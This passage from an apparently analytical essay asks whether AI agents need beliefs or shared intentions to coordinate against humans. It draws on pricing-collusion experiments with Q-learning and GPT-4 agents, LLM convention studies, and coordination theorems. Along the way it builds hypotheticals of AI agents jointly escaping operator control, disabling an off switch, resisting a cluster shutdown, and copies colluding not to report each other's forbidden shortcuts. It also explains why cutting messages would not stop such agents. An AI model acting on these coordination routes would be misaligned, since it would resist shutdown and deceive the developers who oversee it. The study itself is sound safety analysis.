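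They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when each firm earns the competitive profit, which is what it earns when neither firm could do better in a single period by changing its own price. The index is 1 when each earns the monopoly profit, which is what it would earn if one owner set both prices to maximize profit. Across all the learning settings tested, the index ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. In a typical setting it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

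To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to lower its price for a single period. The other program then lowered its own price, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent, whatever the size of the original cut. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call this pattern punishment, though the program is only choosing the price with the highest entry in its table.

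Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, made only modest gains. This suggests that most of the extra profit came from the programs adjusting to each other, which coordination requires. The coordination was against humans only in its effect, because the harm to customers was a by-product.

The table is a better candidate for belief than an urn, because its estimates of future profit can be wrong. A generous observer might say that the program believes 1.78 is a profitable price. But the table has no entries for what the rival wants, an agreement or the customers, so if these programs have beliefs, none of them is about acting together.

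### Whether the programs really collude

Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Programs might also charge too much because they have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that some economists call the first kind of collusion genuine and the second spurious, and that Abada and Lambin attribute the results for Q-learning to poor exploration.

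A program updates its entry for a low price only when it charges that price. If it undercuts once at a bad moment, the entry may stay too low for a long time because the program keeps choosing other prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker and colleagues found evidence that updating one option at a time produces the high prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that kept experimenting often enough did not collude.

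Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Within the range they tested, more exploration made it more likely that each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's. In their typical setting, both programs' strategies were best replies in about half the sessions. When a program's strategy was not the best reply, it usually lost the program less than half a per cent of its profit. They concluded that even a clever opponent could have done little to exploit the programs.

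Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenge that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They reproduced both the high prices and the apparent punishment, then switched learning off and tested the finished strategies. They found that prices returning to their old level after a cut does not show that punishment keeps them high. In their account, the programs' response deters only a price cut that no profit-maximiser would choose. Other cuts would be profitable, and prices stay high because the programs never try them.

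If the audit is right, the programs are less like a human cartel than they first appeared. This weakens the claim that machines need thoughts before they can do harm, because customers pay the same high prices and even less thought goes into setting them. It also makes the example a less clear case of coordination, since two programs that separately make the same mistake are not coordinating. The modest gains of programs without memory suggest that such mistakes are not the full explanation, but the mechanism is still disputed.

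Another objection is that the programs learn too slowly. For settings in the middle of the range, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. According to the survey, there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. These simulations alone are therefore weak evidence about actual shops.

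### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Since a station might adopt the software because its market was changing anyway, they used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

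In the study's 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. These results suggest that the software weakened competition, because if it had simply predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too.

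The study cannot show what happened inside the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote it, discuss the possibility that a software supplier coordinates the sellers who use its product. The stations would then be coordinating through a shared cause, like street lamps on one timer, and people at the supplier might have arranged it.

The objection about slow learning does not apply to LLMs, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself about its plans. The agents could not exchange messages,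 and neither was told whether its competitor was a person or a machine.

Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. One version included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other included a note that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each, the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Yet when asked, agents with that version also responded that lower prices sell more. The general result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

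A possible reason appears in the agents' notes. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 5 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price more than it otherwise would have. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

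When a note about the risk of a price war changes what an agent charges, the note looks very much like a belief in the functional sense, so this experiment is not evidence against the functional-belief version. It does count against the shared-intention version. The agents could not communicate and didn't know what they were competing with, so they could hardly have had a joint plan that each knew they shared. They also needed no hostile goal of their own, since their only assigned goal was profit.

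More recent experiments show that this coordination fails easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three LLM agents that took future profits into account raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by only 3 per cent. When LLM agents competed with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods, because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the pricing patterns the LLMs used to try to establish cooperation. Real markets with many sellers and a mix of software may therefore be less prone to collusion than a simulated market with two identical agents.

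Sellers can also avoid competing in ways other than keeping prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLM firms that sold several goods divided the market between them without exchanging messages. It also describes a study of online shopping in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that together exploited biases in the LLM agents shopping for customers.

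### Why competition law has difficulty with such cases

Competition law largely assumes that sellers who harm customers together have agreed to do so. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. A seller may usually watch its rivals and match their prices, as long as it decides independently. According to Calvano and colleagues, authorities have been lenient about collusion without an explicit agreement partly because they think it is extremely difficult for people to achieve.

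Pricing programs might collude more easily than people, and there are no emails or secret meetings to discover. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that businesses might not know what strategy their software had learned. Asking the software may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, although it ran on GPT-4, which had kept prices high in their experiments. Several sellers could rely on the same assurance in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

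One response is to look for high prices instead of an agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices hurt customers however they arise. But it notes Jason Hartline's view that some high prices are better understood as one seller's failure to compete than as collusion. A rule against high prices as such would penalise a seller that had overcharged on its own.

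Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the market, which they could not do with a human executive. The obvious test is to force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this test cannot identify the cause of high prices, so a court that relied on it could mistake one mechanism for another. With LLMs, investigators could also read what the agents wrote. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) concludes from the work of Fish and colleagues that regulators may need to examine instructions and written reasoning as well as prices and code.

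Officials have begun to hold companies responsible for understanding their pricing software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. His remarks do not settle whether two companies have broken the law if their programs independently learned to keep prices high. If both rent the program from the same supplier, prosecutors at least have contracts and people to investigate.

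### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) tested whether groups of LLM agents could settle on a convention. The agents played the naming game, in which two randomly chosen members of a group each pick a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

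Most groups had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five games. The experimenters told each agent to earn as many points as it could, but not that it belonged to a group, and they did not reward the group for agreeing.

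With every model, the groups came to agree on a single letter. With all but the oldest, Llama 2, they did so by about the fifteenth round, where a round is enough games for the whole group to take part. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked each about equally often in their first game. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. By the third game, agents with mixed experiences leaned slightly towards M, which was chosen about 56 per cent of the time. This preference grew in later games until the group agreed on M. A developer who tested agents one at a time, with no memory of earlier games, would have found no preference.

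Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to find how many were needed to overturn an established convention. Similar experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25 per cent of the group. For LLMs, it depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In Llama 3 groups, 2 per cent (one agent in 48) was enough to overturn the weaker convention, while overturning the stronger one in Llama 2 groups took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without outside pressure. Anyone who controlled a few agents might be able to change what all the others did, which could matter for security.

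These agents are much weaker evidence for coordination without beliefs than the urns or the pricing programs. Each agent had instructions to think step by step and predict a player's next choice, and an LLM's prediction may well count as a belief. But the groups' agreement may not have depended much on beliefs. A simple mathematical model, in which players remember names and guess from what they have seen, reproduced how the groups reached agreement. And whatever the agents believed about their own game, nobody had told them that there was a group to agree with.

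### What feedback alone cannot do

Coordination that comes only from feedback can fail badly when conditions change from those in which it developed. Suppose the urn players have succeeded 1,000 times in each state, always with the same code, and then the right acts for the two states swap. Their chance of success falls to about 1 in 500. Failures do not change the urns, so the players keep making the same mistake until a rare lucky draw begins to correct it. Two people would soon notice the failures, and one could suggest swapping the signals.

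Pricing programs recover faster, but they also have to learn again by trial and error. When Calvano and colleagues gave fully trained programs new partners, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs adapted in less than a tenth of the time their original learning had taken, but ended up with somewhat lower profits than before. The survey of algorithmic pricing describes a related failure, in which collusion broke down when programs moved to a different market from the one they had trained in.

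Feedback is even less help with a situation that comes up only once. A pricing program can undercut its rival thousands of times and learn from the results. If agents could escape their operators' control only by all acting at the same moment, they might get a single attempt, and would be switched off if it failed. Unless their training had included something similar, they would have no past successes to repeat, and each would have to work out in advance what the others were going to do.

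## What agents must know in order to coordinate

A defender of the functional-belief version can accept that urns and pricing programs coordinate without beliefs, and still insist that agents need beliefs when they have only one attempt at a joint action. The best support for this version comes from computer science theorems about what agents must know to act together without fail.

### Knowing the preconditions of an action

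A bank wants its cash machines to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and doesn't pay her. The bank's rule is only about her balance, but the machine can't follow it without information about that balance. If it paid Alice while disconnected, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it has the same information in both cases.

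Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, uses this example to introduce the general principle that if a fact is a precondition of an agent's action, the agent must know that fact when it acts. A precondition here is a fact that is true whenever the agent performs the action. To prove the principle, suppose an agent acts without knowing the fact. Then there is a possible situation in which the agent has the same information but the fact is false. If the agent's information determines what it does, it will act in that situation too, so the fact was not a precondition.

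The principle applies to coordination because one agent's action can be a precondition of another's. Suppose one agent may delete a file only after a backup has finished, and a second agent may act only after the first has deleted the file. The second agent must then know that the first knew the backup had finished. Moses proves that each further agent in such a sequence adds another level of knowledge about knowledge. If the agents must all act at the same moment, they need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the relevant fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

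### The coordinated attack

The best-known example is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They start with no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will.

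General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back to confirm. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but the generals need infinitely many levels to coordinate.

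To prove that no cleverer plan would work, suppose that some plan guarantees a joint attack, and consider the case in which the generals attack after the fewest messages are delivered. At least one message must be delivered, because the generals have no plan to attack until one arrives. Whoever sent the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. The other general would then have to attack without that message too, because the plan guarantees that neither attacks alone. But then the generals would attack after fewer deliveries, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest.

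*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this failure with two theorems. If a plan guarantees a simultaneous attack, the attack is common knowledge whenever it happens. If messages can always fail to arrive, they cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become so without them. Generals who insist on being certain that they will attack together will therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

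Common knowledge can make a difference even when everyone already knows the fact. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. Alice and Bob are both muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both answer no. When he asks again, Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. She now answers yes, and Bob, reasoning the same way, does too. If the father had told each child privately instead, neither could have worked it out.

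Reliable messages don't solve the problem if their timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and one robot sends another a message at noon. The sender can't be sure that the message has arrived until one second past noon. The receiver doesn't know when the sender sent it, so it must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of being sure that the other is sure takes more time, so the robots never reach common knowledge. They could reach it if they shared a clock and the message stated when it was sent.

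### What these proofs mean by knowledge

All this talk of knowing what others know makes it sound as if the agents need a rich mental life. But the proofs use an unusually undemanding definition of knowledge. An agent's local state is whatever information it has available to act on, such as the contents of its memory. The agent *i* knows a fact in situation *s* if

the fact is true in every possible situation s′ where state_i(s′) = state_i(s).

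The design of the system determines which situations are possible. Moses applies the definition to the switch on a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is never lit with the switch in that position. If the bulb can burn out, the switch does not know that the lamp is lit when it is on. Moses also says that a designer can describe a ten-line program as having knowledge, even though "it has no soul". His theorem covers "conscious" actions, meaning only that the agent's local state determines whether it performs them.

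Under this definition, even common knowledge requires no thought. If street lamps share a single timer, and their bulbs and wires never fail, then whenever one lamp is lit, all of them are. Each lit lamp therefore knows that all the lamps are lit, knows that every other lamp knows this, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* notes that common knowledge seems to require each agent to learn infinitely many new facts. The lamps have common knowledge because they are wired together, without learning anything.

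The theorems are therefore about information, and the impossibility result would be the same for agents with much richer minds. Halpern and Moses prove it for any definition of knowledge under which an agent can know only true things and its knowledge depends only on what it started with and has observed since. They also say that, strictly speaking, people can never gain common knowledge of a new fact, because it is always somewhat uncertain exactly when each person takes it in.

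A defender could answer that the information must guide the agent's actions, which already makes it close to a belief in the functional sense. The cash machine's record of Alice's balance changes with the evidence and determines whether she gets her money. But if that record counts as a belief, or if the urns have beliefs, then requiring beliefs rules out very little. The theorems also cover only agents that must never act wrongly. The urn players sometimes fail, and nothing guarantees that pricing programs will keep prices high, so neither has to meet the theorems' conditions.

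### The email game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even a large number of confirmations can be no help in coordinating perfectly rational players who lack common knowledge.

In a simple version of his game, two agents each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always earns 0. If there is an opening and both agents take the risky action, each earns 10. An agent that takes the risky action alone, or when there is no opening, loses 15. An opening exists half the time, but only agent 1 can see whether there is one. When there is an opening, agent 1's computer automatically emails agent 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, until a message goes missing. Each message has probability e of going missing. Each agent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

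Suppose agent 1's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either the message went missing, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that agent 1's own message went missing is therefore

e / [e + (1 − e)e] = 1 / (2 − e).

If e is 0.1, this is about 0.53. It is always more than half, and it is the same for the last message in a long exchange as for the first. The agents can then reason as follows:

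1. If there is no opening, agent 1 can see that and plays safe.
2. If agent 2 has received nothing, the chance that there is no opening is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, so agent 2 plays safe.
3. If agent 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, there is a 0.53 chance that agent 2 received nothing and will play safe. The risky action is worth at most 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15, or about −3.2, so agent 1 plays safe despite seeing the opening.
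4. If agent 2 has sent one confirmation and received no reply, there is a 0.53 chance that the confirmation went missing. Agent 1 would then be in the position described in step 3 and would play safe, so agent 2 plays safe too.
5. The same calculation applies to an agent that has sent two messages, then three, and so on.

No finite number of messages is enough. When e is 0.1, the computers exchange ten messages on average. Both agents usually know that there is an opening and that the other knows it too, but they still pass it up every time.

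*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion holds with more realistic timing and more players, and may hold if the players decide for themselves whether to communicate. But in the simple version, the agents would do better if someone had switched off the confirmations in advance. Agent 1 could then take the risk whenever it saw an opening, and agent 2 whenever it received the message. They would fail only when the message went missing, so agent 1 would earn an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 per opening. Two simple programs that ignored missing confirmations would do just as well, so in this game they would coordinate better than agents that reason carefully about each other's reasoning.

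Informing both agents in the same way can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who does this, and shows that the players can then coordinate on the risky joint action if few enough messages go missing. With the payoffs above, suppose the mediator emails each agent separately and one email in ten goes missing. An agent that receives the email and expects the other to act on it can again expect to earn 7.5. The risk is worth taking as long as fewer than four emails in ten go missing. A web page that both agents check could serve as the mediator.

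### How agents coordinate without certainty

Banks, airlines and armies coordinate every day, so the theorems must require more than practical coordination does. Halpern and Moses identify the extra requirement as guaranteed and exactly simultaneous action, and they describe several ways to relax it.

If messages can be lost, relaxing the timing alone doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals still can't guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But they can make it very likely. General A could send three messengers by different routes and attack whatever happens, while General B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of capture, A will attack alone only one time in a thousand. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because A no longer requires certainty.

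If every message is sure to arrive within a known time, agents can guarantee that they will act within a short interval of one another. Distributed databases often work this way. Different sites record the same transaction at slightly different moments, and engineers plan for the short time when their records may disagree. A sender can also tell every agent to act at six o'clock by its own clock, and their actions will then be as close together as their clocks. Halpern and Moses add that agents can often safely act as if they had common knowledge, if nothing they observe would ever reveal that they don't.

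Agents running on the same computers could use all of these methods. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base what they know entirely on one shared memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. Real agents have private information and may read a shared file at different times, so they would only come close to common knowledge. Operators can make joint action riskier by cutting or delaying messages between agents, but they can't rely on the theorems to stop agents that will accept a small chance of failure.

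### What flexible behaviour requires

An agent that accepts some risk still needs a reason to expect its partner to act. In a new situation, the agent can't base this expectation on having done the same thing before, so a defender of the functional-belief version can argue that it must work it out from a model of the world. However, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that an agent doesn't need such a model because it can keep checking the world itself.

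Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Brooks's approach can't produce an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals. Their goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. Their theorem rests on the following assumptions:

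- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chance of each result of an action depends only on the present state and the action, and never changes.
- The agent can see the whole state, and always does the same thing given the same goal and the same history.
- On every goal in the class, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve.

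A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability of one such change, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's behaviour alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.7 and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate will be within about 0.07 of the true value. For goals with up to 1,001 sub-goals, it will be within about 0.02.

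The observer gets this estimate by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The robot can choose to aim for the door opening at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, "more than r" is the better bet. When r reaches 7, "at most r" becomes better, with a 62 per cent chance of success. If the observer raises r one step at a time and a near-perfect robot switches at 7, the observer can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. An agent that makes more mistakes may switch a little early or late, so the error in the estimate depends on δ.

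Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the method's last assumption, but the average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

There are two important exceptions. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without containing any such model, because it needs to know only which action is best. A competent agent may also estimate rare events poorly. If an event's probability is one in a thousand, the error allowed in the example with 101 sub-goals is almost five times that probability. An agent could therefore be very good at its work and have little idea how often a colleague or an operator will respond unusually to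 its actions.

The theorem is about a single agent, but its partners can be treated as part of its environment. If the way a partner responds never changes, an agent that can achieve many different goals with its help must contain information about those responses. This is probably the strongest argument for the functional-belief version, because it covers situations the pair have never encountered. The argument is weaker if the partners have hidden memories, or if they learn from one another, which changes the chances of each result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but partners that learn remain a difficulty.

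### Whether a world model is a belief

The theorem shows that a capable agent's behaviour tracks how things are, at least for events that aren't too rare. But a functional belief must also respond to evidence and guide action. Richens and colleagues say that the agent must have "learned" its model, but their proof covers any agent that performs well enough, even one whose programmer wrote every response in advance. The proof therefore doesn't show that the agent would change its model if the evidence changed.

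The theorem also doesn't show that the model guides what the agent does. A huge printed table could give the right action for every goal and every possible history, much like the rule book in Searle's room. An observer could recover a world model from the table, even though looking up an action doesn't involve using one. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that behaviour encodes a world model, but that this doesn't show that the agent plans with it or settle what the agent knows.

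Richens and colleagues also criticise a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They object that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule to do the same thing in every state. Their own result is much stronger, because an observer recovers enough information to predict what will happen. But the printed table shows that a milder form of the objection still applies to it.

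People also use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that it can mean anything from a system that predicts what will happen next to one that generates future observations and actions together. Zhu also explains that one model can both predict and choose actions. A search for a separate component that stores an agent's beliefs may therefore fail even in an agent that predicts well.

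In practice, nobody could build the table except for the smallest environments. With 20 states and five actions, there are up to 10^20 possible histories of ten steps, and the table would need an entry for each goal as well. A real agent that flexible has to produce most of its responses from something more compact, and an internal model is the obvious candidate. Researchers have found internal features that represent the board in some game-playing networks, and they can alter those features to see whether the network's moves change to match. If the moves do change, the representation guides action, which the theorem alone can't establish.

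### Which kinds of coordination need beliefs

The functional-belief version is false as a claim about all coordination, because urn players and street lamps coordinate without beliefs. A single attempt at coordination doesn't necessarily require beliefs either. A programmer could set a million devices to shut down at the same moment next year, and the devices would need no expectations about one another because the programmer had arranged the shutdown in advance.

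The claim that machines need beliefs to coordinate is much more plausible when they must act together in a new situation and nobody has arranged the coordination for them. To succeed reliably across different goals and partners, they almost certainly need functional beliefs about how those partners will respond, though an agent without them might succeed once by luck. The world-model theorem and the impracticality of the alternatives together support this conclusion but don't prove it.

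This kind of coordination includes most of what people fear from capable AI agents, such as jointly working out how to get around a restriction that none of them has seen before. Agents with poor models of one another would be bad at it. But today's stronger LLMs probably don't lack beliefs in general, so their ability to coordinate depends more on what they can learn about one another and how much risk they will accept when acting on it.

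## Shared intentions, and what copies of one system can do without them

The shared-intention version requires a joint plan that each participant knows to be joint, in addition to beliefs about how partners will respond. Philosophers of action have tried for decades to define such a plan, though they have mostly written about people doing things together, such as singing duets or painting houses.

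### What a pact adds

Searle posed the problem in "Collective Intentions and Actions" (1990). When it starts to rain in a park, scattered picnickers all run to a central shelter. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor dance performance. An observer might see no difference, but the people are acting together only in the performance.

Searle imagines a graduating business-school class that has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand and believes that people help humanity best by pursuing their own interests. In one version, each graduate sets out to get rich in order to help humanity, knowing that the others are doing the same. In the other, the graduates first meet and make a solemn pact to do this. They might behave identically for the rest of their careers in both versions, but Searle holds that they act jointly only if they made the pact.

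Even without a pact, the graduates pursue the same ultimate goal and are aware of one another's intentions, as Tieffenbach (2013) points out in *Invisible-hand explanations*. She argues that people can even act to help bring about a collective result without acting jointly, if they see that result as the sum of their separate actions. In the same way, a hundred agents could each want an off switch disabled, know that the others want it too, and disable it through their separate actions, without any plot.

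The behaviour matches in Searle's example partly because the pact is an agreement to act separately. Pacts make more difference when the work is shared. The three agents on the imaginary computer cluster each gained 0.27 by preventing a shutdown, and the work took 0.5 in total from their gains. Without a pact, the translator might notice that the other two could split the work, giving up 0.25 each, and still benefit. By leaving it to them, the translator would gain the full 0.27 instead of about 0.10. But the others can reason the same way, and if all three leave the work to each other, the operators shut the cluster down.

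If the agents make and keep a pact, each does its share despite this temptation. The pact also gives the other two a reason to take over if the accounts agent gets stuck. The agents can settle in advance who does what, since otherwise all three might start on the same third of the work.

### Three accounts of acting together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, quotes the conditions that Bratman proposed in 1993. Two people share an intention to paint a house if:

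- Each intends that they paint the house.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of detailed plans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Plans mesh if it is possible to carry out all of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, so they don't share an intention to paint it. According to Bratman, a shared intention serves to coordinate people's actions and planning, and to give them a framework for bargaining over the details.

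Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, accepts the general approach but doubts that all of Bratman's conditions are needed. People in a desperate cause might form the right intentions with little confidence that the others will persist, so their plan would not be common knowledge. Ludwig suggests that if they succeed, they have still acted together. He also describes saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, so they can't respond to one another's difficulties as Bratman's later account requires. If Ludwig is right, agents can plot together without common knowledge, which they can't gain from messages that might not arrive.

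The condition about meshing plans is harder to drop. In another of Ludwig's cases, two rival gangsters each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other's plan, and both plans begin with a meeting at the same deserted lot. Both men intend that they go to New York together, and their plans mesh until they reach the lot, but they clearly don't share an intention to go.

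Margaret Gilbert thinks shared intention involves a joint commitment. People create it by each expressing readiness to commit, and they can cancel it only if everyone agrees. If Jack and Sue are walking together and he strides ahead, she is entitled to rebuke him. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that accounts built from personal intentions have difficulty explaining the obligations behind such rebukes. Bratman replies that shared intentions usually involve these obligations but don't have to. He imagines a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together, and he denies that the plunderer could have any obligation to loot harder. Gilbert answers that the plunderer does have an obligation, but not a moral one.

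Predicting what machines will do requires knowing whether they keep their commitments, not whether they are obliged to. Researchers could test whether a machine keeps its commitments by offering it a better option halfway through a joint task.

Searle believed that no set of intentions of the form "I intend" adds up to a "we intend". He regarded "we intend" as a basic kind of intention that exists in each individual's mind. A footballer who blocks an opponent, for example, does so as part of "our" executing a pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's view implies that someone can have such an intention alone. A man who thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car has one even if the stranger is only stretching before a run.

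Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, objects that matching intentions of this kind might be a coincidence. He imagines three strangers who each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. By chance they set off their explosives on the same afternoon and destroy the bridge. Each had an intention of the form "we intend", yet they didn't intentionally destroy the bridge together.

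Copies of one AI model could come closer to acting jointly than these dreamers do. If the same training led every copy to conclude that "we" should get around some restriction, their agreement would not be a coincidence, and each copy might have good reason to expect the others to agree.

### Children, ants and simpler accounts

Several psychologists claim that children first act jointly at around their first birthday. Examples of joint action in young children include tidying up toys with a partner and bouncing a ball together on a large trampoline. The psychologists also think that such activities help children learn what beliefs and intentions are. Butterfill argues that if this is true, Bratman's account can't cover all joint action. Bratman's conditions require people to have intentions about one another's intentions, so a child who could meet them would already understand much of what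 the activities are supposed to teach.

Butterfill thinks there may be more than one kind of joint action, so he doesn't conclude that Bratman is wrong. He begins with a much simpler case, in which certain ants trap a large insect and many workers then sting it. Each ant's behaviour is organised around the insect's death, which results from all their stings together. People sometimes do the same without knowing it. For example, a man drags a boat towards the sea, unaware that a woman is pushing the other end and that it wouldn't move without her.

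Butterfill wants more than this for joint action, but less than Bratman. He proposes that agents have what he calls a shared goal if:

- There is one goal to which each agent's actions are or will be directed.
- Each agent can identify the others without relying on knowledge of that goal.
- Each expects the others to act towards it.
- Each expects the goal to result from everyone's actions together.

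Two men who each want a barrel in a boat can meet these conditions and so lift it together, though either could have lifted it alone in a different way. Each man needs expectations about what the other's actions are directed at, but he needn't think about the other's intentions, promise him anything, or know that they share a goal. Even then, the men may fail to coordinate if, for example, each is so desperate to do the job alone that he sabotages the other.

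Butterfill wants these conditions to help agents choose methods suited to working with others rather than alone. In *Shared Goals and Development*, Blomberg gives a counterexample to show that they don't fully do this, and proposes an amendment that he thinks is still undemanding enough for young children.

The agents on the cluster would meet Butterfill's conditions once each expected the other two to help keep it running. His account therefore counts against the claim that machines need shared intentions to coordinate against humans, but not against the claim that they need functional beliefs.

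### When copies face the same choice

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating at all. Suppose developers have two copies review each other's code, and each finds that the other has taken a forbidden shortcut. Each must decide separately whether to report it. Both start with 3 points. A copy gains 1 point for reporting the other and loses 3 if the other reports it, so its final score is:

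| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **It stays silent** | 3 | 0 |
| **It reports** | 4 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, each copy earns one more point by reporting than by staying silent, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both report. Cooperation between the copies would be bad for the developers, who rely on them to report each other.

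Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes, and neither copy's choice affects the other's. If the chance that the other stays silent is p, then silence is worth 3p on average and reporting is worth 3p + 1, so causal decision theorists conclude that each copy should report.

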